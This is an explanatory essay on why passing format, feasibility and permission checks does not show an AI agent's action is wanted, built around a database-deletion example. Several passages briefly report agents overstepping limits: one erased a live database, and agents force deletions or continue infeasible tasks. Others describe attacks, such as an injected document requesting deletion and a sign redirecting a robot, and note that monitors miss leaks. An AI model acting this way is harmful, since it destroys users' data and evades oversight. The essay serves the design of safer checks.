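# Why verifying that an action is possible cannot show that it is wanted

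## What a check reads and what it can certify

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a database command or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. Robots can work similarly, with a model or planner choosing the motions. The choice can be wrong, so developers place checks between the choice and its effect. A check is any procedure that reads a proposed action, and perhaps other information, and returns pass or fail. Checks on agents and robots usually test the format of an action, whether the system can carry it out, or whether it stays within some limit. A pass is useful, but it does not show that the person who set the task wants the action, because the same command can reach the check whether or not that person wants it.

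Suppose a developer at an online shop has two databases on her server. `shop_live` contains the customers' orders, and `shop_test` is an old copy. She asks an agent to delete the old test database, and the agent sends `DROP DATABASE shop_live`. The server runs PostgreSQL, a common open-source database system. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* reference page, the command deletes the directory containing the data and cannot be undone. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, discusses a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database.

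### Five questions about one command

| Question | What the check has to read | Result for `DROP DATABASE shop_live` |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well-formed? | The command and the declared format | Pass |
| Is it feasible? | The command and the present state of the server | Pass, at a quiet hour |
| Is it permitted? | Who is acting, and the rules or grants that cover them | Pass |
| Does it meet the written goal? | A goal that someone wrote down, and the state after the command | Depends on the goal |
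| Is it wanted? | Evidence of what the developer meant | Fail |

An action is well-formed if it matches a declared format, with the right fields, the right types and allowed values. PostgreSQL's grammar for `DROP DATABASE` consists of those two keywords, an optional `IF EXISTS`, a name and an optional `FORCE`. A parser needs only the command's text and that grammar, so it would accept the command with any database name, even if no database has that name.

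An action is feasible if the system can carry it out in its present state, within stated physical or technical limits, so here the check has to look at the server. The database must exist, the command cannot be inside a transaction block, and neither the agent's own session nor anyone else may be connected to the database. By day the shop's website is connected to `shop_live`, so the command fails and the orders are safe. They are safe only by luck, because the rule concerns databases in use, and live databases happen to be in use most of the time. At night, with the website down for maintenance, the same command succeeds. It may also succeed by day if the agent reads the error message and tries again with `FORCE`, which makes PostgreSQL attempt to terminate the open connections. The deletion that the developer does want, of `shop_test`, fails if a forgotten script is still connected to that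 database. The rest of this example assumes that it is night.

An action is permitted when a rule, grant or credential covers both the actor and the action. Only the owner can drop a PostgreSQL database, so the check reads the acting account and the owner of `shop_live`. The agent works under the developer's account, and she owns both databases, so the command passes regardless of what she asked for that morning.

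A check could detect that the command is unwanted only by reading something from the developer: her request, a policy derived from it, or her answer to a question. It would also have to determine which of the two names on the server "old test database" refers to.

UT Austin teaches a similar sequence of checks for an agent that publishes grades. A schema check rejects a request with no student numbers in it. A check on meaning rejects an unknown course or student, and a policy check rejects an agent that isn't allowed to publish grades. An approval check then rejects any request whose scores or recipients have changed since a person accepted it. Only the approval check depends on a person's decision about these particular scores and recipients.

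Designers disagree about how to classify a misspelled name. UT Austin treats an unknown student as an error of meaning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) classifies a call as ill-formed if it names an unknown object or has the wrong number or type of arguments. In the paper's test environment, an ill-formed call returns an error and changes nothing. A well-formed action whose preconditions fail ends the run, because in a deployed system such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Under either scheme, the check stops `shop_lvie` but not `shop_live`, because `shop_live` exists.

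### Executable plans, valid plans and the goal someone wrote

Automated planning, the part of AI that computes sequences of actions, has exact terms for some of this. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) restate the field's textbook definitions in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ starting from a state s₀, and applying the effects of each action aᵢ to the state sᵢ gives the next state sᵢ₊₁. The plan is executable if the precondition of each aᵢ holds in sᵢ. It is valid if it is executable and the goal G holds in the final state sₙ.

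Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write the planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, γ is a function that gives the next state wherever an action is applicable, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of goal states. The tuple reflects the wishes of the person who set the task only to the extent that somebody has put them into G.

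Let the state of the shop's server be the set of databases that exist, so s₀ = {`shop_test`, `shop_live`}. The action drop(x) removes x, on the precondition that x exists, has no open connections and belongs to the acting account. Suppose the written goal is "`shop_test` does not exist". The agent's plan, ⟨drop(`shop_live`)⟩, is executable but ends in the state {`shop_test`}, so it is not valid, and a validator given the goal rejects it. A written goal can therefore expose an error that checks of format, feasibility and permission all miss.

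This protection depends on the goal being complete and correct. The plan ⟨drop(`shop_test`), drop(`shop_live`)⟩ is valid even though it leaves the server empty, because the goal places no condition on `shop_live`. Adding "`shop_live` exists" to the goal fixes this, but someone has to think of adding it. If the agent writes the goal itself, it may confuse the two names there as well. Then G becomes "`shop_live` does not exist", and the validator confirms the plan that deletes the orders.

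This dependence on G does little harm in a benchmark. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues started from formal problems, had a language model describe them in plain English, and checked the descriptions by hand, so the hidden goal was authoritative from the start. Someone deploying an agent starts with the English instead, and must derive any formal goal from it.

On *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for turning descriptions into PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, 94.4% of GPT-4o's outputs looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for one benchmark. The shared lower figure suggests that this is the same evidence, not a second confirmation. The survey attributes what it calls the false-assurance problem to this gap between correct syntax and correct meaning. False assurance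 is having more confidence that an action is wanted than the passed check supports.

These figures are a poor guide to current models, and Planetarium covers entire problem descriptions, not only goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked for the goal alone and got far better results. Six models, all from 2025, handled 92% to 96% of 90 informal requests correctly. But half of the requests had no equivalent in the formal vocabulary supplied, and the right response was to say so. Each model wrote a formal goal for between two and four of those 45 requests, and a validator would pass any plan that achieved such a goal.

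*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks that need no answer key. A generated problem had to parse, use its domain's vocabulary correctly, yield a plan that passed a standard validator, and satisfy a language-model critic that compared the problem with the original description. The researchers note that "the planner and validator only assess executability". On problems involving time and numerical quantities, with one worked example in the prompt, 73.3% of the outputs passed every check, but only 6.7% matched the reference version. This gap overstates the number of errors, since a problem can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description. A small manual audit gives more direct evidence, finding that three of twelve outputs the critic had accepted misrepresented the task. The main runs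 used GPT-4.1 mini, but the same pattern appeared with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A good model probably writes the right goal most of the time when the task is narrow and the request is clear. When the goal is wrong, the validity check cannot detect the error, because it takes the goal as given.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification was right for the people who will use the product. In NASA's *Product Validation* guidance, verification means producing evidence for every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation means comparing the product with the expectations of its customers and users, in the environment where it will work and with actual users if possible. The guidance also discusses systems that pass verification and then fail validation.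 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems and treats both verification and validation as necessary for assurance, the broader judgement that a system performs as intended.

Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the program does what was requested. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the proof shows that a program started in an allowed state ends, if it ends at all, in a state with the required property. Someone chose the definitions of "allowed" and "required", and judging whether they capture the request is a separate task, called validation. An agent that writes its own specification can get an easy proof by restricting the allowed inputs to a simple case.

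Verification compares the delete command with the specification "`shop_test` does not exist", while validation finds out whether that specification captures what the developer meant. NASA validates a design and relies on acceptance tests for later units of the same product. This routine does not transfer neatly to agents, because an agent receives a new specification with every request, and validating the agent before launch does not validate those later specifications. More software cannot validate them by itself either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

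### What "wanted" means

An action is wanted if it is what the person who set the task meant the agent to do. This covers her literal request, the purpose behind it, and any conditions she left unstated but would insist on. An action can satisfy some of these and not others.

The wording of a request alone may allow two readings. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One person means [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, and another means [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. Either program would be correct for one of them. "The old test database" is similarly ambiguous on a server with three test databases.

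Knowing the developer's purpose helps to choose between readings of her request, but it cannot replace the request. If she wants to cut her storage bill, deleting `shop_live` may well serve that purpose better than deleting `shop_test`, but she would be horrified. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes between a person's immediate desires, her final goals and her "background desiderata", the implicit standards she might not mention even if asked about her goals. A programmer expects the agent not to switch to another programming language, for example, and the shop's developer expects it to leave the orders where they are. She may also expect it to back up `shop_test` before deleting it, because a colleague keeps the only record of an unsolved bug there.

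An agent can follow a request word for word and still do something unwanted. Suppose an engineer pointed the website at `shop_test` last month and nobody told the developer. `DROP DATABASE shop_test` matches her request and meets the obvious written goal, but it also destroys the current orders.

An action does not become unwanted just because a user regrets it a year later. The conditions that count are those she would have insisted on at the time if someone had raised them. An action can also be wanted without being permitted, since she may want to delete a database that belongs to another team. Sometimes she has no settled view. If she has never thought about whether to keep a backup, there may be no definite answer until somebody asks her. Anthropic instructs Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine.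 Both instructions are relevant to checks as well as agents, because a check can only read evidence of what someone wants, and that evidence can be limited.

### The guards in use

Three kinds of guard do much of the checking on agents and robots. A schema guard enforces a declared data format on a model's output, either by checking the finished output or by constraining it during generation. A tool-call validator checks that the tool an agent requests exists, that the arguments fit and that the preconditions hold. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) describes one that can check a payment script against the preconditions of every call before the script runs. A robot safety filter is a controller that passes a command unchanged if the command keeps the robot inside a safe set of states, and otherwise alters it.

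Permission checks, which test whether the actor has authority for the action, are often used alongside these guards. Unlike all of these, an intent check also reads evidence of what the person wants. By the end, someone who must build such guards, or approve a system that has them, should be able to say what information a given guard reads, which mistakes like the agent's would get past it, and therefore how far a pass supports the belief that the action is wanted.

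## Why a pass adds so little evidence of intent

A check's verdict depends only on what the check reads. Suppose a second online shop has the same server setup as the first, with databases named `shop_live` and `shop_test`. Its owner has moved the business to another host, confirmed that all the orders arrived there, and asked her agent to delete `shop_live` from the old server. Her agent and the first developer's agent both send `DROP DATABASE shop_live`, to servers in the same state and from accounts with the same rights. The owner gets what she asked for, but the developer, who only wanted her old test copy deleted, loses her customers' orders. Any check that reads only the command and the server gives both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

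### The same-inputs argument

Let a be the proposed action, s the state of the system (including the acting account and its rights), and i what the person who set the task wants. A check of format, feasibility or permission computes some function c(a, s), but whether the action is wanted also depends on i.

1. Whenever a and s are the same, c(a, s) is the same.
2. Two people can face the same a in the same s, where one of them wants a and the other does not.
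3. If c(a, s) is a pass, the check lets through an action that one person does not want. If it is a fail, the check blocks an action that the other person wants.

This holds however c works, whether it is ten lines of code or a very capable language model. Running ten validators in a row does not help, because "all ten pass" is also a function of a and s. Randomizing the check does not help either. If it passes the command with probability p, it makes an error with probability p in the developer's case and 1 − p in the owner's, and these always add up to 1.

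A better model helps in a limited way. Let η be the share of cases with the same a and s in which the action is wanted. If both kinds of error count equally, the best possible check passes the action when η is above one half and fails it otherwise. It is still wrong in a share min(η, 1 − η) of those cases. A model trained on a lot of database work may estimate η well, for example by learning that people seldom want to drop a database with "live" in its name. If only 5 in 100 such commands are wanted, the best policy is to fail them all, including the five that are wanted. To pass those five and still fail the rest, the check needs another input, such as the users' requests.

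*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) defines safety and authorization separately for robots. A safety policy S(s, a) equals 1 when action a is safe in state s. An authorization policy Π_M(s, t) gives the set of actions that mission M authorizes in state s at time t. In the paper's example, a delivery robot's mission is to take a package to Room 101, but a malicious sign redirects it to Room 103. The drive to Room 103 involves no collision or speeding. If the mission had named Room 103, the same drive would have been authorized, but S(s, a) would have had the same value because it does not depend on M. Even M only records what somebody wants, and the researchers note that a signature on it does not prove that its author wrote it correctly.

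Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a similar argument about tool calls. They write auth(a) for the authority an action exercises and A for the authority the user granted. An action exceeds the granted authority when auth(a) is not a subset of A. The text of the call `delete_user(7731)` contains nothing about A, so no function of that text can decide whether the deletion exceeds it. They also argue that training cannot make a model safe in this respect, because the model's input does not include the user's intent or the authority the user granted.

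That second claim is too strong. An agent's model usually reads the user's request, which is evidence of what the user wants. In Li and Zhao's example, a retrieved document asked for the account deletion "as part of QA testing", and the base model refused, so it must have been using something in its input. A version trained to resist such attacks complied with 78% of them, so training can make a model worse at resisting them. The same-inputs argument applies to a guard that reads only the call, but one that also reads the request can tell the owner from the developer, although it may still misjudge them.

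*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem with the same structure. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy at other times. Suppose it offers a meeting on Tuesday at three. One assistant would have offered that slot whatever her reasons for being busy at other times, while another chose it partly because she has a confidential interview. A monitor that reads a single run observes the same thing in both cases. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong about the first assistant, and if it stays silent, it misses the leak in the second. This holds for every monitor limited to that observation, whatever model or procedure it uses.

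The theorem is about leaks, not about whether an action is wanted, but the researchers' experiment shows that a new input can change a judgment. Nine language models judged the actions of a constructed violation one at a time. They approved almost all of the actions and blocked them about as often as they blocked a harmless control. When the same models could compare the two runs side by side, they flagged the violation.

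### What a pass does give

A pass is evidence of intent whenever unwanted actions fail more often than wanted ones. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(wanted given pass) = P(pass given wanted) × P(wanted) / P(pass)

If every wanted action passes, the first term is 1 and the formula becomes

P(wanted given pass) = P(wanted) / P(pass)

The odds that an action is wanted are the ratio of wanted to unwanted actions. A pass multiplies these odds by 1 / P(pass given unwanted). This factor depends only on how often the check lets unwanted actions through, so even a strict, formal and expensive check barely changes the odds if it passes most unwanted actions.

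Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 900 are wanted, and all 900 pass.

| Unwanted calls that fail | Total passes | Share of passes that are wanted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 990 | 90.9% | 1.11 |
| 60 of 100 | 940 | 95.7% | 2.5 |
| 91 of 100 | 909 | 99.0% | 11.1 |

The top row describes a schema guard that works during generation, so no call can fail it. Such a guard may be well worth having, since other software can then parse every call. But because every call passes, a pass leaves the chance that a call is wanted at 90%. To raise that chance to 99%, a check would have to fail 91 of the 100 unwanted calls, which is unlikely if it does not read the request.

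These percentages are averages over all calls, and they can be badly wrong for one kind of call. Suppose that only 1 in 20 attempts to drop a live database is wanted, and that the check again rejects a tenth of the unwanted ones. A pass then raises the chance that the command is wanted from 5% to 5.5%. Someone who had seen only the overall figure of 90.9% would be far too confident that the call that deletes the orders was wanted.

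Wanted calls sometimes fail too, and then the factor is P(pass given wanted) / P(pass given unwanted). If 90 of the 900 wanted calls fail along with 10 of the 100 unwanted ones, the factor is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and a pass is no evidence of intent. If 180 of the wanted calls fail, 720 of the 810 passes are wanted. That is 88.9%, compared with 90% of all calls, so a pass is slight evidence that the action is unwanted. PostgreSQL's rule about open connections can have this effect at night, when a forgotten script's connection keeps `shop_test` from being dropped and nothing is connected to `shop_live`.

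A second check adds evidence of intent only by catching unwanted calls that the first one missed. Suppose a schema guard fails ten unwanted calls and a tool-call validator also fails ten. If they fail the same ten, the share of passing calls that are wanted stays at 90.9%. If the validator fails a different ten, the share rises to 91.8%. Two checks that both look for missing arguments will mostly catch the same calls.

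Retries make a pass even weaker evidence of intent. Suppose the agent gets three attempts at each task. If it misreads a task the same way every time, and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of failing the check, the probability that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Roughly 978 tasks then end in a pass, and the passing call is wanted in 900 of them, or 92.0%, compared with 95.7% without retries. The error messages help the agent find a call that passes, but they don't show which database the developer meant.

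Using the formula on a real system requires an estimate of how many calls are wanted, which would have to come from an audit. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) doubt that anyone can establish whether a call was wanted, even after it is made. A system can confirm afterwards whether an action stayed under budget, but what the user wanted is in her mind, and her later feedback partly measures what she was willing to tolerate. They therefore call "verified intent" a category error and recommend that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, openly uncertain estimate for intent.

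The recommendation is good, but the reason for it is overstated. The developer can say without hesitation that she did not mean `shop_live`. There is more doubt about conditions she had never considered, such as a backup. An estimate of P(wanted) will probably be based on many clear cases and some that nobody can classify with confidence.

### Wanted under one description, possible under all

There is also a philosophical reason why an action's feasibility does not show that it is intended. Part of Anscombe's account of intentional action in *Intention* (1957) is that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs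 to Smith. There is only one act of sawing, but if someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can truthfully answer that he was not aware he was doing that, and under that description the act is not intentional.

Davidson (2001) gives a similar example in a 1963 essay collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one act with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler. A true statement about what someone wants can become false when one true description of an act is replaced with another.

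Whether an action is possible does not depend on how it is described. If the man can saw this plank, and the plank is Smith's, then he can saw Smith's plank. If the website runs on `shop_test` without the developer's knowledge, deleting the old test database is the same act as deleting the current orders. She wants the deletion under the first description and would be appalled by it under the second. The server can carry it out under both, because they describe the same deletion. A feasibility check can therefore use whatever description is convenient, such as the name in the command. A check of intent has to use the descriptions that matter to her, and the command may contain none of them.

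*AIRGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the example of an email address that is valid and appears in a document the agent has read, but belongs to someone who should not receive the message. A format check passes the address whether or not it belongs to the person the user had in mind.

Davidson adds that wants are general in a way that acts are not. When he turns on the light, he does it at a precise moment and in a particular way, but indefinitely many other acts would have satisfied his want equally well. The developer's request likewise leaves the agent to decide when to do the deletion, whether to use `FORCE`, and whether to make a backup first. The developer may be indifferent to the hour and care a great deal about the backup, but the command would look the same if she cared about the hour and not the backup.

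The contrast does not always hold, because some uses of "can" do depend on how the action is described. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, points out that someone who does not know how to play chess cannot play it, even if she could move the pieces in ways that happen to fit the rules. A check on a finished command can ignore this kind of know-how, because the agent has already written the command and the only remaining question is whether the server will execute it.

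People can also bring about a result intentionally without wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a version of another Anscombe case, in which a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he does not desire their deaths. Similarly, suppose the developer learns that the website now runs on `shop_test` and tells the agent to go ahead anyway. She may regret losing the orders, but she has accepted the loss, and the deletion is no longer the agent's mistake, even though the command and the server are unchanged.

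### "Ought implies can" works in one direction

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is associated with Immanuel Kant. Vranas defends an exact version of it, on which, as a matter of conceptual necessity, an agent who has an obligation to do something at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity to do it at that time. He argues that an obligation to act brings with it a reason to act, that reasons for action apply only to potential actions, and that an agent's potential actions are those it has the ability and opportunity to do. For the agent at the shop, ability would roughly mean having a database tool and the owner's account, and opportunity would mean that nobody is connected to the database.

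If an agent ought to do something, then it can do it, so showing that an action is impossible rules it out. It does not follow that the agent ought to do whatever it can. Suppose a developer owns twenty databases, all idle, and asks the agent to delete one. A feasibility check rules out any name that is not on the server, but all twenty databases pass, including the nineteen the developer did not ask to delete.

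Even the valid inference, from a failed check to the conclusion that the agent should not be taking the action, holds only for a particular time. Vranas discusses a debtor who must repay a bank by nine o'clock but is robbed of the money ten minutes before. On his account, her obligation to repay by nine lapses when she can no longer meet it, and is replaced by a new obligation to repay as soon as she can. Similarly, if the drop command fails at noon because the website is connected, this shows only that the agent should not be dropping that database at noon. The agent may still have to delete it in the evening.

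Philosophers dispute the principle that "ought" implies "can". Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that it seems compelling but is false in many contexts. If he is right, an impossible action can sometimes be obligatory, so a failed check does not always rule out an obligation. A passed check is still no stronger as evidence, because "ought" does not follow from "can" whether or not the principle is true.

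The principle is also about obligations, while a check of intent is about what somebody wants. Aristotle's distinction between wishing and choosing, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, fits checks better. People can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but they choose only what they think they can bring about themselves. Someone deliberating about means gives up a line of search when he finds it is impossible, for example because it needs money he cannot get. In the same way, a feasibility check lets an agent drop a command that the server would not execute anyway, but it does not show that the person should give up her aim, or that the next command on the list serves it.

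### Can a narrow interface leave only wanted actions?

A designer could avoid much of this trouble by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose its only tool is `delete_test_copy()`, which takes no arguments and can only drop `shop_test`. On an ordinary day, every call that runs deletes the right database. This is good engineering, and it would have saved the orders. But it works because the designer supplied the evidence of intent that the check lacks, by deciding beforehand which database people want to delete. In the formula, the narrow tool raises P(wanted) before any check runs, and the pass adds no more evidence than it did before.

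The designer's decision can also go out of date. If the website has moved to `shop_test`, one call to the tool deletes the current orders. Even when the tool names the right database, the developer may want to wait until a colleague has copied his notes. To close those gaps, the designer would have to build a tool for a single deletion at a specific time, which would be no more useful than running the command himself.

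Broader permissions have the same limitation. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a call can stay inside every scope granted to an integration and still exceed what the user asked for. The system it describes can ensure that a call never exceeds the fixed policy, but its guarantee that a call stays within the user's expressed intent depends partly on how faithfully a separate record captures her request.

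Li and Zhao recommend least privilege, letting an agent exercise only the authority its user granted. A tool limited to one folder is safer than one that can reach the whole account, but somebody has to choose the folder, and they list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. Narrow interfaces work best for repeated tasks that a designer can foresee. Whoever approves such an interface should review its list of tools as claims about what users want, because later checks will not test those claims.

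### Feasible actions are wanted more often

A pass is often some evidence that an action is wanted, because an agent's feasible actions tend to be wanted more often than its infeasible ones. The formula gives the amount. For example, an agent that misreads a task may invent a database or leave out an argument, and a check that catches such mistakes makes the remaining calls more trustworthy.

How much evidence a pass provides depends on which mistakes the agent makes, and these change. Suppose a check rejects 60 of the 100 unwanted calls in every 1,000, all for invented names, and a newer model gets those 60 calls right. Now 960 of every 1,000 calls are wanted, and the 40 remaining mistakes all pass. The system is slightly better, with 96.0% of passed calls wanted instead of 95.7%. But a pass, which used to multiply the odds that a call was wanted by 2.5, now leaves them unchanged. A team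 that applies the old factor to the new model's accuracy counts the same improvement twice.

Attackers deliberately weaken the correlation. The sign in Chepuri and Srivastava's example sends the robot to a room it can reach, because a sign naming an unreachable room would not get the package delivered anywhere. An attacker who knows the checks will look for unwanted actions that pass all of them, and for those actions P(pass given unwanted) is close to 1.

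### Wanting what cannot be done

People also want things that are impossible, at least for the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. The developer is in a similar position if she wants `shop_test` deleted now, without interrupting anyone's work, while a colleague's script is connected to it. The command should fail the check, but her aim is reasonable. If the agent gives up silently, she will assume that the database is gone, and if it tries again with `FORCE`, it may stop a script that her colleague needs. The agent should tell her about the connection and ask what to do.

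*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should hold back, distinguishes several such cases. When a request omits information logically needed to identify the right action, the agent should ask for it. When a request contradicts itself, the agent should refuse and explain the contradiction. The study does not count a request as contradictory merely because it is unusual, as when a user confirms that she wants two copies. An agent that refused such a request would be wrongly treating a strange preference as impossible to satisfy.

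Agents often continue with tasks they cannot complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested them on tasks for which they lacked a necessary capability. The best performer, GPT-5.5, continued in 23.5% of the infeasible cases on average. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should not assume that an agent will stop and ask after one failed command.

Stopping without asking can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that has paid a holding deposit on an apartment for its user. The letting agency's agent then demands her complete bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly halts the process. She loses the deposit and receives a generic error message. Although the demand exceeded a permission rather than being infeasible, the difficulty is the same. Had she handled the application herself, she could have negotiated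 or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman would have the system give her that choice before it aborts, because she bears the loss either way.

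## Schema guards: correct format, wrong content

The shop's agent can also move money between the shop's bank accounts. It writes a request in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields with values, and the bank's software reads the fields and makes the transfer. To stop unreadable requests from reaching the bank, the developer adds a schema guard. She uses JSON Schema, a standard notation, to specify which fields a request must have and what each may contain.

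```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sender":    {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ACC-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "recipient": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ACC-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount":    {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000},
    "currency":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD"]}
  },
  "required": ["sender", "recipient", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
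}
```

Each `pattern` line requires "ACC-" followed by four digits. The amount must be above zero and at most 5,000, and the currency must come from the `enum` list. A call must contain exactly these four fields.

The shop's current account is ACC-1001 and its savings account is ACC-2002. Wages are due on Friday, so the developer asks the agent to move €4,000 from savings to the current account. The agent sends this:

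```json
{"sender": "ACC-1001", "recipient": "ACC-2002", "amount": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The call satisfies the schema, but the agent has swapped the sender and the recipient, so the transfer takes €4,000 out of the payroll account. A permission check would probably allow it too, since the developer owns both accounts.

| Mistake in the call | Guard's verdict |
|---|---|
| No `currency` field | Fail |
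| `amount` is the text "four thousand" | Fail |
| `currency` is "GBP", which is not on the list | Fail |
| `amount` is 40000, above the maximum | Fail |
| `amount` is 400 instead of 4000 | Pass |
| `recipient` is ACC-7310, an account the agent invented | Pass |
| `recipient` is ACC-1010, which belongs to a stranger | Pass |
| Sender and recipient swapped | Pass |

A stricter schema would catch some of these errors. If the developer replaces the two patterns with a list of her own accounts, the guard rejects both the invented account and the stranger's. The swapped call still passes, because both fields allow either account. Standard JSON Schema has no keyword that compares two fields, so the guard would also accept a transfer from ACC-1001 to itself. The developer could instead select both accounts on a screen and have the application write them into the schema as fixed values. The guard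 would then reject the swap, but only because the schema now contains part of her request.

### Checking afterwards or constraining the model

The simplest guard is a validator that runs after generation. It parses the text, compares it with the schema, and returns either a pass or a list of errors. The surrounding software can then drop the call, show the errors to a person, or send them back to the model for another attempt.

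Constrained decoding works during generation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and at each step it assigns a probability p(t) to every token t. The decoder works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) · m(t) / Σᵤ p(u) · m(u)

Here m(t) is 1 if the schema allows token t at that point and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all tokens u.

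Constrained decoding can turn a request that the schema does not cover into a different request. Suppose the developer asks to transfer 4,000 Egyptian pounds (EGP), and assume for simplicity that each token is one letter. The model gives EGP a probability of 90%, USD 8% and EUR 2%. A validator that checks the finished call would usually receive EGP and reject it, and the developer would learn that her bank tool does not handle that currency. Under constrained decoding, the first letter can be E or U, and E has a probability of 92%. After E, the only letter allowed is U, so 92% of the calls use EUR. Those calls pass, and each moves many times more money than she asked for.

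The result doesn't even follow the model's ranking of the valid answers, since the model gave USD four times the probability of EUR. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on this distortion, which found that simple constrained decoding favors output that is valid in form but worse in meaning.

### How often valid records are wrong

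Singh and colleagues measured the gap between format and content. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each model's answer with a reference answer that people had written and reviewed. The test used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned or complex PDF documents, and 115 on recorded meetings. All models received the documents and meetings as text, so the test does not measure vision or speech recognition.

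GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score. Its results on the seven measures were as follows.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Answers that parse and satisfy the schema | 99.3% |
| Type safety | Values of the declared type | 99.3% |
| Path recall | Expected fields that are present | 98.8% |
| Structure coverage | Agreement between expected and returned fields, counting extra ones against the model | 98.1% |
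| Faithfulness | Values, with partial credit for shared words | 86.9% |
| Value accuracy | Values that match the reference exactly | 79.8% |
| Perfect response | Records that match the reference completely | 46.9% |

The last row matters most for an agent's call, because a transfer with three correct fields and the wrong recipient is a wrong transfer. Errors also compound across values. If each record has three values, and each value has an independent 80% chance of being right, only about half of the records are entirely right.

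These figures mostly describe the Wikipedia records, which carry about 93% of the weight in the overall scores, and the perfect-response figure excludes the meetings. On the meetings, 86.9% of GPT-5.4's answers satisfied the schema, but only 18.0% of the values were right. On the Wikipedia records, 99.97% of its answers satisfied the schema and 48.6% were perfect. Because nearly every answer passes, passing doesn't raise the chance that an answer is perfect above 48.6%.

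The benchmark probably overstates how many answers are wrong in a way that matters. Exact matching gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for a correct list in a different order. One of the example schemas has a free-text field called `reasoning`, and two correct explanations will rarely use identical words. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so a model that reasons before answering may do better. Models released since April 2026 may also do better. The researchers have a commercial interest too, since they work for JigsawStack, use interfaze.ai email addresses, and tested a model called Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth.

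Some of the errors are clear. In one meeting, the participants set a product's target market at ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". The answer has the right field and type and a plausible range, so only someone who checks the transcript will notice the mistake.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the schema improves the values. They ran three models on the meetings twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. But the benchmark scores every value in a failed answer as zero, so value accuracy rises whenever more answers pass. Enforcement gave Gemini more usable answers, but accuracy among the answers that passed (value accuracy divided by the pass rate) barely changed, from about 27.6% to 28.2%. The same calculation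 shows equally small changes for the other two models.

GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8% with schema enforcement on, so a provider's promise to enforce a schema does not replace a final validator. The test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have caused the drop, since a record cut off partway does not parse.

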